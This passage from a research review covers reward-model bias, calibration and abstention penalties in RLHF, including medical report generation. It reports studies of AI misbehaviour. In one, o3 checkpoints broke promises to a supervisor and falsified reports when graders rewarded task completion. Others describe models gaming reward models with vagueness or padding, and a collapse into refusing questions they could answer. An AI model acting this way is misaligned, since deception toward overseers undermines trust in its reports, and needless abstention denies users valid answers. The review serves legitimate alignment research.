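| | PPO-C | 48.0% | 33.2 points | 0.53 |

Both methods reduced this model's calibration error on all six tests. But accuracy and AUC hardly changed in the table, so most of the improvement probably came from lower confidence on right and wrong answers alike. On the professional questions, which are the closest to high-stakes advice, stated confidence still barely helped users tell right answers from wrong ones.

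A version for DPO did somewhat better. It cut Mistral 7B's calibration error from 49.5 to 29.2 points and raised its AUC from 0.53 to 0.61 when the model reasoned step by step about the professional questions. Some of this improvement came from the extra data, since ordinary DPO on the same data reached 36.8 points and 0.56.

Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF makes calibration worse, but their results are mixed. For direct answers, RLHF slightly raised Mistral 7B's calibration error on five of the six tests but lowered Llama 3 8B's on four, and Llama's accuracy also improved on those four. A biased reward model therefore does not always make the trained model's calibration worse.

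### Differences between reward models and people

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models simply copy their rankers' preferences. A language model rewrote answers to increase one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

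The reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on 39.4 per cent of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they differed on more than half, which is worse than chance. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model.

The training data may partly explain the difference. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4 per cent of the time. The reward models seem to have learned a much stronger preference from this slight imbalance.

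The result for vagueness matters because a vague answer can look cautious. "Probably 7.5 mg once a week, but check" is a useful hedge, while "Dosing varies, and many factors affect it" is hard to prove wrong but gives the patient no useful information. If a reward model penalizes the first kind of answer and rewards the second, a chat model can learn to avoid errors by being vague.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to reduce these biases by training the reward models on additional pairs in which the rewritten answer was always the rejected one. The models' disagreement with people fell to 32.5 per cent.

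### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Correcting a bias in the reward can create a different problem in the trained model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) showed this by training Llama 3.2 3B with the leading Skywork reward model and deducting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer, with four training runs at each setting.

As the length penalty rose from 0 to 8, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent, and stated confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual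 accuracy at their original levels, which suggests the penalty caused both to change.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalizing length discourages hedging, because hedges add words, and that reward models then give higher scores to more confident answers. The experiment tested only a length penalty, but a penalty aimed only at confident wording could fail in a similar way. The chat model could add "I'm not sure" to every answer, become vague, or agree with the user more often, and still invent as many citations. Developers would need to measure these side effects and check whether hedges appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

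An audit of the corrected reward model cannot rule out harmful side effects. Lamparth and colleagues proved that a successful correction and a harmful one can receive identical audit scores, even if the auditors know the true quality of every answer. This is because an audit uses a fixed set of answers, while the effect of training also depends on which answers the starting model tends to give.

Suppose, for illustration, that a corrected reward model gives 2 points to a hedged right answer, 1 to a direct wrong one and 2.5 to a vague one, and that β is 1. The RLHF optimum then multiplies the odds between any two answers by e raised to their reward gap:

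| Starting model | Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hedged right | 60% | 69% |
| | Direct wrong | 30% | 13% |
| | Vague | 10% | 19% |
| B | Hedged right | 20% | 18% |
| | Direct wrong | 30% | 10% |
| | Vague | 50% | 73% |

Both models give fewer wrong answers after training, but model A's answers are mostly useful, while model B's are mostly vague. The reward model is the same in both cases, so its audit score is too.

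Audits that check only rankings also miss changes in the size of rewards. The hedging correction by Fein and colleagues cut one Skywork model's average gap between preferred and rejected answers on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 to 5.2 points, with almost no change in accuracy. Shrinking every gap in that proportion would have the same effect on RLHF as making β about four times as large. The chat model would then stay much closer to its starting point, including in any tendency to fabricate.

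Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without causing another problem. They recommend testing each correction with at least two starting models, either through reinforcement learning or by having the reward model choose among many answers, and reporting changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. They used the second method to test the length correction by Fein and colleagues, which improved results for four of five reward models. They did not test the hedging correction this way.

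*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce several biases together by editing only the weights in the reward model's last step. For each new set of answers, the method estimates which features, such as length, confidence or sycophancy, influence the scores most, and reduces their effect. Across five reward models, it raised average accuracy on three tests of superficial preferences by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. Chat models trained with one of the edited reward models were less verbose and less sycophantic at similar quality, but the judge did not rate them for overconfidence.

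### From the reward model to the trained model

A reward model with better audit scores does not necessarily produce a better chat model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several experiments in which more accurate reward models did not do so. One possible reason is that a reward model can rank answers correctly but give them all nearly the same score, which gives reinforcement learning little signal for improving the chat model.

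*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its scores predicted well how accurately a reward model would choose the best of several finished answers. Results after RLHF also depended on whether the reward model and the chat model came from the same model family. An audit is therefore more informative for developers who use the reward model to select answers than for those who use it in training.

Reinforcement learning can also change what a model responds to. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one capabilities-focused training run without safety training. They further trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences.

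In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but could finish its programming task only by using it. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was honest mainly when it had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. Across 14 programming tests, later versions also kept more closely to the grader's supposed preferences on harmless matters of style.

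Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and did not measure overconfidence or fabrication. If what they found also happened in ethics tuning, a chat model could learn to hedge only where it predicted that hedging would score well. A reward model could then pass every audit while the chat model trained on it still confidently told users things it had made up.

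## Training experiments on general questions

Because audits cannot determine how a trained chat model will behave, researchers also train models with a penalty for errors and compare them with models trained without one. Most of these experiments use short questions with known answers, so that a program or another language model can grade each reply.

### Ranking answers by accuracy

The earlier experiments used ranked pairs of answers, as in ordinary preference training, but changed the criterion for ranking them. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues ranked answers by factual accuracy and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. The main difficulty was finding a reliable way to decide which of two answers is more accurate. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) applies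 the same method to summaries, combining several automatic measures because each is sometimes wrong.

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) ranked answers by whether they were correct and whether a second language model, acting as a listener, accepted them. The ranking favored right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected, so a model gained by sounding sure when it was right and doubtful when it was wrong. After training on trivia questions, Mistral 7B and two Llama 3 models (8B and 70B) expressed confidence that better matched their accuracy, as judged by the simulated listener. They also abstained more often and gave more truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

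Both methods used DPO-style training on pairs collected in advance. As the model changes during training, those pairs no longer represent the mistakes it makes. Most researchers have since moved to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers throughout training and an automatic checker scores them.

### Rewards of +1, 0 and −1

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used the simplest reward of this kind:

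reward = +1 if the answer is right, 0 if the model abstains, −1 if the answer is wrong

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with another language model comparing each reply with the known answer. In the control, an abstention scored −1, the same as an error. These are the results for Llama on CRAG when the prompt also included retrieved documents:

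| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 50.5% | 43.7% | 5.8% |
| DPO, new pairs each round (best of four rounds) | 57.5% | 29.5% | 13.0% |
| Abstention scored as an error | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

TruthRL gave half as many wrong answers as the control, but its share of right answers was about 4 percentage points lower. The control had almost stopped abstaining, because "I don't know" scored no better than a guess. Training on fixed DPO pairs hardly helped. Refreshing the pairs helped for three rounds, but the share of wrong answers rose again to 33.9 per cent in the fourth.

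Most of the abstentions were appropriate. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, TruthRL abstained 84.5 per cent of the time, while some other models answered nearly all of them wrongly. The training also carried over to school mathematics, where errors fell from 16.3 to 12.7 per cent and correct answers rose slightly.

The drop in correct answers was larger on three other sets of questions that the model had not trained on. Averaged over all four sets, TruthRL answered 44.4 per cent of questions correctly and 18.8 per cent wrongly, compared with 52.2 per cent and 47.7 per cent for the control. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. Wei and colleagues judged their models mainly by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, the same rule they used in training.

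They also varied the reward for abstaining. With a reward of −0.5, the model abstained on 15.4 per cent of CRAG questions and got 26.9 per cent wrong. With a reward of +0.5, it abstained on 33.7 per cent and got 15.8 per cent wrong, but the share it got right fell to 50.5 per cent.

### Larger penalties

With a penalty of 1, a model does best by answering whenever it is more likely right than wrong, which is too low a bar for a drug dose. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested error penalties (λ) from 0 to 20 with a method called Reinforced Hesitation, keeping the other two rewards the same.

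Their main experiment used logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver must work out who is which from what the islanders say. The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3 1.7B for each penalty, on 80,000 puzzles. With no penalty, about 15 per cent of answers were wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, fewer than 2 per cent were wrong, and the models abstained on 5 to 10 per cent of easy puzzles and 60 to 95 per cent of hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on everything.

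The model with a penalty of 10 nearly ended up the same way. About 80 steps into training, it was abstaining on 97 per cent of easy puzzles. By step 300 that had fallen to 10 per cent, while it continued to abstain on more than 95 per cent of hard puzzles. A developer who stopped the run at step 80 would have concluded that the penalty was far too high.

On competition mathematics, with Qwen3.5 4B, the trade-off was more gradual:

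| Penalty | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and reduced right answers by only 1 point. Raising the penalty to 10 removed another 3.5 points of errors but reduced right answers by almost 25 points, so about seven right answers were lost for every error avoided. That trade is worthwhile if an error is ten times as bad as a right answer is good, but not if the two matter equally.

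Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that when a cautious model declines a question, a less cautious one should try it. They asked the mathematics models in order of penalty, from 10 down to 1, and took the first answer. This got 88.5 per cent of questions right and 6.9 per cent wrong, about the same as the penalty-1 model alone. Passing declined questions to a person might work better, but the researchers did not test that.

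### One model for several levels of caution

Training a separate model for every penalty is expensive, and a chatbot may get a question about a film and a question about a drug in the same conversation. Mohamadi and colleagues tried using a single model and stating the penalty in its prompt. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. They suspected that training treated the changing penalties partly as noise.

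As described earlier, He and colleagues did get one model to respond to a stated confidence target. They used this reward for a target p:

- right answer: (1 − p)ᵇ
- wrong answer: −p(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹
- abstention: 0

Changing b changes the size of the rewards but leaves the confidence threshold at the target, p. For a target of 0.9, b = 0 gives +1 for a right answer and −9 for a wrong one, while b = 1 gives +0.1 and −0.9. With b fixed at 0, the model learned early to distinguish between targets, but its abstention rate swung sharply because a few very large penalties dominated the updates. When b was fixed at 1, the model behaved almost the same for every target. The researchers therefore raised b steadily from 0 to 1 during training.

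The experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, trained on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 questions accompanied by documents. Learning to abstain did not make the models noticeably less capable. When the prompt set the target at zero, so that they had to answer, their accuracy was within about a point of that of models trained only to answer correctly.

The method was weakest on factual recall. He and colleagues measured how far the accuracy of the given answers fell below the target, averaged over targets from 0 to 0.9, with a shortfall of zero for any target the model met. On HotpotQA, where the prompt includes the documents, the 4B model's average shortfall was 1 point. On SimpleQA Verified, which tests recall of obscure facts, it was 38.1 points, compared with 38.9 for the model trained only to be right. The new model made fewer errors because it abstained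 more, but the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable. Invented citations and doses are failures of factual recall, so success on mathematics is weak evidence that the method would prevent them.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also give its answer together with a number for how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a method called RLCR. The reward subtracts a Brier score, the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome:

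reward = y − (s − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

If an answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right, stating either 0.9 or 0.5 earns 0.45 on average, while stating the true figure of 0.7 earns 0.49. An honest model with a chance q of being right earns q² on average, so it also gains by finding better answers.

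Not every scoring rule has this second property. If the logarithmic score, another standard measure of forecasts, replaced the squared gap, an honest answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right would earn −0.31 on average. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, which would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, having removed one or both of the relevant documents from two-thirds of them. The control used the same training without the Brier score. As before, an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance:

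| Test | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Control | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 0.69 |
| Six other tests | None | 53.3% | 40 points | 0.54 |
| | Control | 53.9% | 46 points | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 21 points | 0.68 |

The AUC is the most encouraging figure. RLCR helped a user tell right answers from wrong ones, whereas the corrections by Leng and colleagues mostly lowered confidence in both. One likely reason is that Damani and colleagues checked answers against the truth, while Leng and colleagues relied on which answers a reward model scored higher.

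A calibration error of 21 points on unfamiliar questions is still large. RLCR also never withholds an answer. In training, a wrong dose labelled "10 per cent confident" incurs a penalty of only 0.01, but the user sees the dose unless the developer hides answers below some confidence threshold. When He and colleagues added such a threshold, their method came closer to the accuracy targets than RLCR at both model sizes. On a combined score for accuracy and willingness to answer, RLCR did better than their method with the 4B model and worse with the 30B model.

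### How a model can stop answering

The penalty-20 model that abstained on every puzzle showed a more general failure, which Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, call the abstention trap. They trace it to the way GRPO, the training method described earlier, adjusts each answer's score by comparing it with the others in its group. A positive adjusted score makes that kind of answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

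Here are four possible groups of eight answers, with rewards of +1, 0 and −1:

| Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average reward | Adjusted score, right | Adjusted score, wrong | Adjusted score, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | −0.75 | – | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | −0.50 | +2.12 | −0.71 | +0.71 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | +1.15 | −1.15 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | +0.50 | +0.71 | −2.12 | −0.71 |

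In the top row, the abstentions score 0, which is above the average of −0.75, so training makes abstention more likely. This happens in every group that has only errors and abstentions, however they are divided. For a question the model cannot answer, that is the intended effect. The trouble comes from what happens next:

1. Early in training, the model fails many questions, so groups with errors and abstentions but no right answer are common.
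2. Each of these groups makes "I don't know" more likely.
3. The same parameters produce the answers to every question, so the model also starts to abstain on questions it could have answered.
4. Right answers appear in fewer groups, and groups like the one in the bottom row, which discourage abstention, become rare.
5. Eventually all eight answers to every question are abstentions. They have the same score, every adjusted score is zero, and the model stops learning.

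Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. With 64 questions in each update, the model soon abstained on every question. Accuracy still fell sharply early in training when they used larger batches.

A tiny reward for abstaining can have the same result. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a model that could search Wikipedia, giving it 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. In theory, the model should abstain only when its chance of being right is below 5 per cent, but it abstained 99.9 per cent of the time and gave no right answers. GRPO probably contributed, because it makes a reward of 0.05 count as much as 1 in a group with only errors and abstentions. But when the researchers first trained the model on 5,000 worked examples of searching, it still answered most questions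 even with a reward of 0.2 for abstaining.

### Why the model may not recover

RLHF-style training includes a deduction for moving away from the starting model, which ought to pull a silent model back towards answering. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, proved that this safeguard can fail. They treat the decision to answer as a single number v, with the probability of answering a = σ(v). The push on v from one question is then:

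push = a(1 − a) × [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)]

The part (1 + λ)q − λ is the average score for answering, where q is the chance of being right. The last term pulls v back towards its starting value, v₀. But a(1 − a) multiplies everything in the brackets, and it is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers one time in a hundred, and about 0.0001 at one time in ten thousand. As the model answers less often, the effect of the reward for answering and the pull towards the starting model both weaken.

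According to the proof, collapse can happen only if answering every question loses points on average, the questions share the mechanism that decides whether to answer, and the model chooses during training whether to abstain.

An invented example shows why the problem is easy to miss. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 4, and the model is right 95 per cent of the time on 30 per cent of questions and 20 per cent of the time on the rest. Answering everything scores an average of −1.875 per question, answering nothing scores 0, and answering only the easy questions scores 0.225. A model that stops answering altogether therefore achieves most of the possible improvement, and a developer watching the average reward sees it rise steadily.

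Che and colleagues confirmed the collapse in Qwen2.5 1.5B, using a mix of trivia questions that would lose the model points if it answered them all. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time, so it had kept the knowledge. In a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run, a 7B model also collapsed within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000.

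These runs did not divide by the standard deviation, so collapse can happen without that step. Che and colleagues analysed the division and found another problem. Once answers are rare, a group of eight usually contains at most one, and that answer's adjusted score is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Training then favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50 per cent, although with a penalty of 9 the threshold should be 90 per cent. A model can therefore stay silent on questions it could answer correctly while its training rewards guesses on others.

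TruthRL avoided collapse, and Che and colleagues suggest this is because its data did not meet the first condition. That explanation fits the Llama results with documents, where the untrained model gave more right answers than wrong ones, but it does not fit all of the experiments. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B without documents answered 30.6 per cent of CRAG questions correctly and 48.1 per cent wrongly. After training, it answered 24.9 per cent correctly and 8.7 per cent wrongly, and abstained on the rest. So losing points on average makes collapse possible but does not guarantee it.

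### Remedies for collapse

Gao and colleagues make the reward for abstaining depend on the other answers in the group. If at least one is right, right answers score +1, while abstentions and errors score −1. If none is right, abstentions score +1 and errors −1. In the first of two training stages, half the questions use an ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so groups without a right answer have no effect. The second stage uses the new reward for every question.

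| Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| +1, 0, −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

KARL produced 7.8 points more right answers than the fixed reward, but also 5.2 points more errors. KARL is better if an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, but the fixed reward is better once the harm is more than 1.5 times the benefit. In high-stakes advice, the harm is well above that threshold.

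The reason is KARL's rule for groups that contain a right answer. In a group of eight with one right answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions, KARL scores the abstentions as badly as the errors, so a single lucky guess can teach the model to keep guessing.

In the search experiments, Zhang and colleagues based the reward for abstaining on how often the model had answered each question correctly before this training, and reduced the reward whenever the model abstained more than expected. For the model that had seen worked examples, this lowered wrong answers from about 44 to 28 per cent and right answers from 55.2 to 52.9 per cent.

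*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the full count of right and wrong answers in the group to estimate the probability that the model's accuracy on the question is below 50 per cent. It rewards abstention more as that probability rises. For the group with one right and five wrong answers, the probability is 94 per cent and each abstention scores +0.44. Errors lose an extra 0.5c², where c is the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer, so a confident error scores worse than a hesitant one. The method reduced calibration error by an average of 31 per cent across two models and three sets of questions.

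Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence, as in RLCR, but the reward gives more weight to correctness than to the Brier score. After training, the developer hides answers whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold. In their 7B run, the system answered 98 per cent of the questions the model was able to answer, with 94 per cent accuracy. However, the confidence came from a small added component that read the model's internal activity, so the result does not show that a model would state its confidence accurately in words.

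Training can also leave a model abstaining too little, because a reward can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the samples. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained a two-billion-parameter model that almost never said "I don't know" to mathematics problems. With a reward of −0.25 for abstaining and −1 for an error, it finished with 34 per cent wrong answers and no abstentions. When they first trained it on examples that paired "I don't know" with problems it had failed, it abstained on 44 per cent of problems with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, and on 96 per cent with a reward of 0. Their tests used only about 100 questions, but when Gao and colleagues used only the ordinary reward in their first stage, their model also stopped abstaining and never started again.

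### What carries over to human rankings

A careful ranker will prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer. The same comparison arises in a group with only errors and abstentions, so rankings made up mostly of such pairs could also teach a model to abstain. None of these researchers tested this with human rankers. A sensible precaution would be to include many pairs in which a right answer is ranked above "I don't know", taken from questions that the model usually answers correctly.

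Sampling several answers to a question also helps rankers judge how reliably a model can answer it, which they cannot see from a single comparison. When a pharmacist marks eight sampled answers to a question about methotrexate, "I don't know" should rank low for that model if seven are right and high if only one is. Marking eight answers takes the pharmacist longer than making a single comparison.

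A large penalty for wrong answers gives some protection when markers miss errors. Suppose markers accept 40 per cent of wrong answers as right. With a penalty of 1, a wrong answer then scores −0.2 on average, and the confidence threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.17. With a penalty of 9, a wrong answer scores −5 on average, and the threshold drops only from 0.9 to 0.83.

A severe penalty does not protect against markers who reject right answers. With a penalty of 9, if markers wrongly reject one right answer in ten, a right answer scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 on average. Answering is then never better than abstaining, even for a model that is always right. Even with a penalty of 1, when Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that marked answers with a simple, unreliable rule-based check, TruthRL abstained on about 96 per cent of questions and got none right. Developers who want severe penalties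 therefore need markers who can recognize a correct answer in unfamiliar wording as well as catch errors.

These experiments, mostly on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, show that a penalty can change how often a model answers. Wei and colleagues also trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose errors fell from 28.6 to 21.0 per cent. None of the rewards accounted for how much harm a wrong answer would do. Gao and colleagues add that marking replies as right, wrong or abstained suits long answers poorly. For example, a page of medical advice that makes nine true statements and recommends one fatal dose does not fit any of the three categories.

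## Training experiments in medicine and other high-stakes fields

Medical training experiments mostly involve longer text, such as replies to patients, X-ray reports and treatment plans, so researchers need a way to decide which of two texts is better. For this, they have used clinicians' example answers, hospital records and other language models. None of the seven experiments covered in detail here trained a model on specialists' rankings of its answers, although specialists judged some of the results.

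### Clinicians' example answers

Google's Med-PaLM was an early attempt to adapt a general model to a field where wrong answers are dangerous. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) started from Flan-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model with general instruction tuning. They left its parameters unchanged and trained a "soft prompt", a set of numbers that the model receives before each question. The training used medical examples, and four clinicians helped to choose the best answers. It relied only on imitating these examples, with no rankings and no penalty for errors.

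For the test, one panel of clinicians answered 140 health questions of the kind the public asks. Nine other clinicians rated these answers and both models' answers without knowing who or what had written them. Each answer had one rater.

| Share of answers | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| In line with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
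| Left out important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Contained incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |

Med-PaLM left out much less and gave far fewer answers that raters thought could cause harm, but slightly more of its answers contained false or inappropriate statements. That increase, about four answers in 140, could easily be chance. Even so, Med-PaLM's rate was 13 times the clinicians'. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write more detailed answers, which omit less but contain more statements that could be wrong. If so, much of the fall in possible harm probably came from more complete answers rather than less fabrication.

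The researchers also tested abstention without further training. They had Flan-PaLM make 41 attempts at each question in a set modelled on the US medical licensing exam, and withheld its answer when too few attempts agreed. When they withheld 45 per cent of the answers, accuracy on the rest reached 82.5 per cent, compared with 67.6 per cent in the main test, where the model answered every question.

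### Invented earlier examinations

Radiologists often compare an X-ray with the patient's earlier ones. Models trained on their reports learn to do the same, and may write that a shadow on the lung has grown since the last scan even when they were given only one image. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried to remove these made-up comparisons with DPO.

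GPT-4 supplied the preferences. The researchers took about 20,000 radiologists' reports from the public dataset MIMIC-CXR, choosing ones likely to mention an earlier examination. GPT-4 went through each report line by line, keeping lines that made no comparison, rewriting those that were partly comparative ("Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present") and deleting those that meant nothing without the earlier image. In each pair, the edited report was the preferred answer and the original was the rejected one.

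Most lines are the same in both versions, and the researchers worried that ordinary DPO would also penalize the correct lines in the rejected report. They therefore tried giving unchanged lines less weight when calculating a report's log-probability:

weighted log π(report) = (sum over changed lines) + γ × (sum over unchanged lines)

Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores the unchanged lines. The two controls were the model before this training and a copy trained to imitate GPT-4's edited reports.

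A program counted references to earlier examinations in the reports for 1,383 test cases by searching for words such as "unchanged" and "previous". For 33 of those cases, a radiologist or trainee radiologist also read all five versions of the report, without knowing which model wrote each one, and looked for errors serious enough to affect the patient's care.

| Training | Lines per report mentioning an earlier examination | Reports with a major error |
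|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 64% |
| Imitating edited reports | 1.28 | 61% |
| DPO, γ = 1 | 0.42 | 64% |
| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 85% |
| DPO, γ = 0 | 0.39 | 70% |

DPO removed most of the invented comparisons, while training the model to imitate the edited reports removed few. The training evidently had to include the rejected versions as well as the preferred ones, which supports using rankings rather than example answers.

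The reports were still unreliable, however. Nearly two-thirds (21 of 33) had a major error both before and after ordinary DPO, and with γ at 0.5, 28 did. It is odd that the middle setting did worst, and 33 cases are too few to be sure it did, but this version was also the only one to score significantly lower than the untrained model on an automatic measure of clinical accuracy. Because it had the fewest invented comparisons, a developer who counted only those would have picked it as the best.

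GPT-4 removed only about 60 per cent of the references, so many of the preferred reports still contained some. It also marked about 11 per cent of lines for deletion. If it deleted "Heart size is stable" and no other line covered the heart, the preferred report no longer mentioned the heart. A model could learn from such pairs to avoid inventions by leaving things out.

### Using radiologists' reports as the standard

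*CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used radiologists' reports to rank whole AI-written reports by quality. A model called CheXagent wrote four reports for each X-ray, and an automatic judge scored each one against the radiologist's report. The reports with the highest and lowest scores became a training pair. The researchers tried two judges: GREEN, a language model for evaluating radiology reports, and BERTScore, a general measure of how similar two texts are.

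Training on preferences based on GREEN scores encouraged padding. With the DPO settings that scored best on GREEN, reports grew from 56 to 140 words on average, mostly through repetition. Hein and colleagues then chose settings by a length-corrected score. When a report was longer than the radiologist's, they divided its GREEN score by the ratio of its length to the radiologist's. With the settings chosen this way, DPO reports averaged 69 words.

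A separate program compared 14 findings in each report with those in the radiologist's version. On a scale from 0 to 100, CheXagent's average score rose from 47.9 to 51.4 after DPO with GREEN and to 53.7 after DPO with BERTScore. BERTScore, the general measure, therefore worked better than GREEN, the medical one, perhaps because GREEN was easier to exploit. With a stronger model, CheXagent-2, the gains were small and mostly not statistically significant. One radiologist looked at the new reports for only three patients.

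These methods assume that the radiologist's report is complete. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* by asking two radiologists to re-examine X-rays from CheXpert, another public dataset. The original reports had left out 16 of 142 cases of fluid around the lungs, 21 of 55 cases of partial lung collapse and 14 of 32 enlarged hearts. Some of these may be disagreements between radiologists rather than omissions, since the researchers counted a finding as present if either radiologist thought it definitely or probably was. Doctors can also have good reasons to leave findings out. In intensive care, for example, they may order an X-ray only to check the position of a tube.

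Because of these gaps, preference training can penalize a model for a correct finding. If the model correctly mentions an enlarged heart that the reference report omits, the mention counts as an invention. The method by Hu and colleagues, which sorts a model's errors by comparing its report with a reference, would have the same weakness.

Kobayashi and colleagues changed the DPO loss to allow for missing findings. A language model edits each report into two versions, one that mentions a particular finding and one that omits it. The loss for that finding is:

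loss = α L(mention, reported) + L(omit, all) − α L(omit, reported)

L(mention, reported) is the DPO loss for preferring the version with the finding, averaged over X-rays whose original reports include the finding. L(omit, all) is the DPO loss for preferring the version without the finding, averaged over all X-rays, and L(omit, reported) is the same loss averaged over X-rays whose original reports include the finding. α is the share of X-rays that really show the finding.

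Suppose 50 of 100 X-rays show an enlarged heart, but only 35 reports mention it. Ordinary DPO would train the model to omit the finding in the other 65 cases, even though 15 of those X-rays show it. The corrected loss uses the 35 reported cases to estimate how much all 50 add to the loss for omitting the finding, and subtracts that amount.

To test the correction, the researchers deleted 10 to 30 per cent of the true findings from a clean set of reports. Models trained with ordinary DPO detected fewer findings as the deletions increased, but those trained with the corrected version still detected 76 to 77 per cent when 30 per cent had been deleted. They did not report noticeably more false findings.

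The correction worked less well on real reports. On 500 X-rays that five radiologists had labelled, it recovered more of the findings missing from the original reports than ordinary DPO did, but it did not recover more enlarged hearts. The method assumes that radiologists omit a given finding at random, but the unreported enlarged hearts differed from the reported ones. Some models also reported findings that weren't there somewhat more often.

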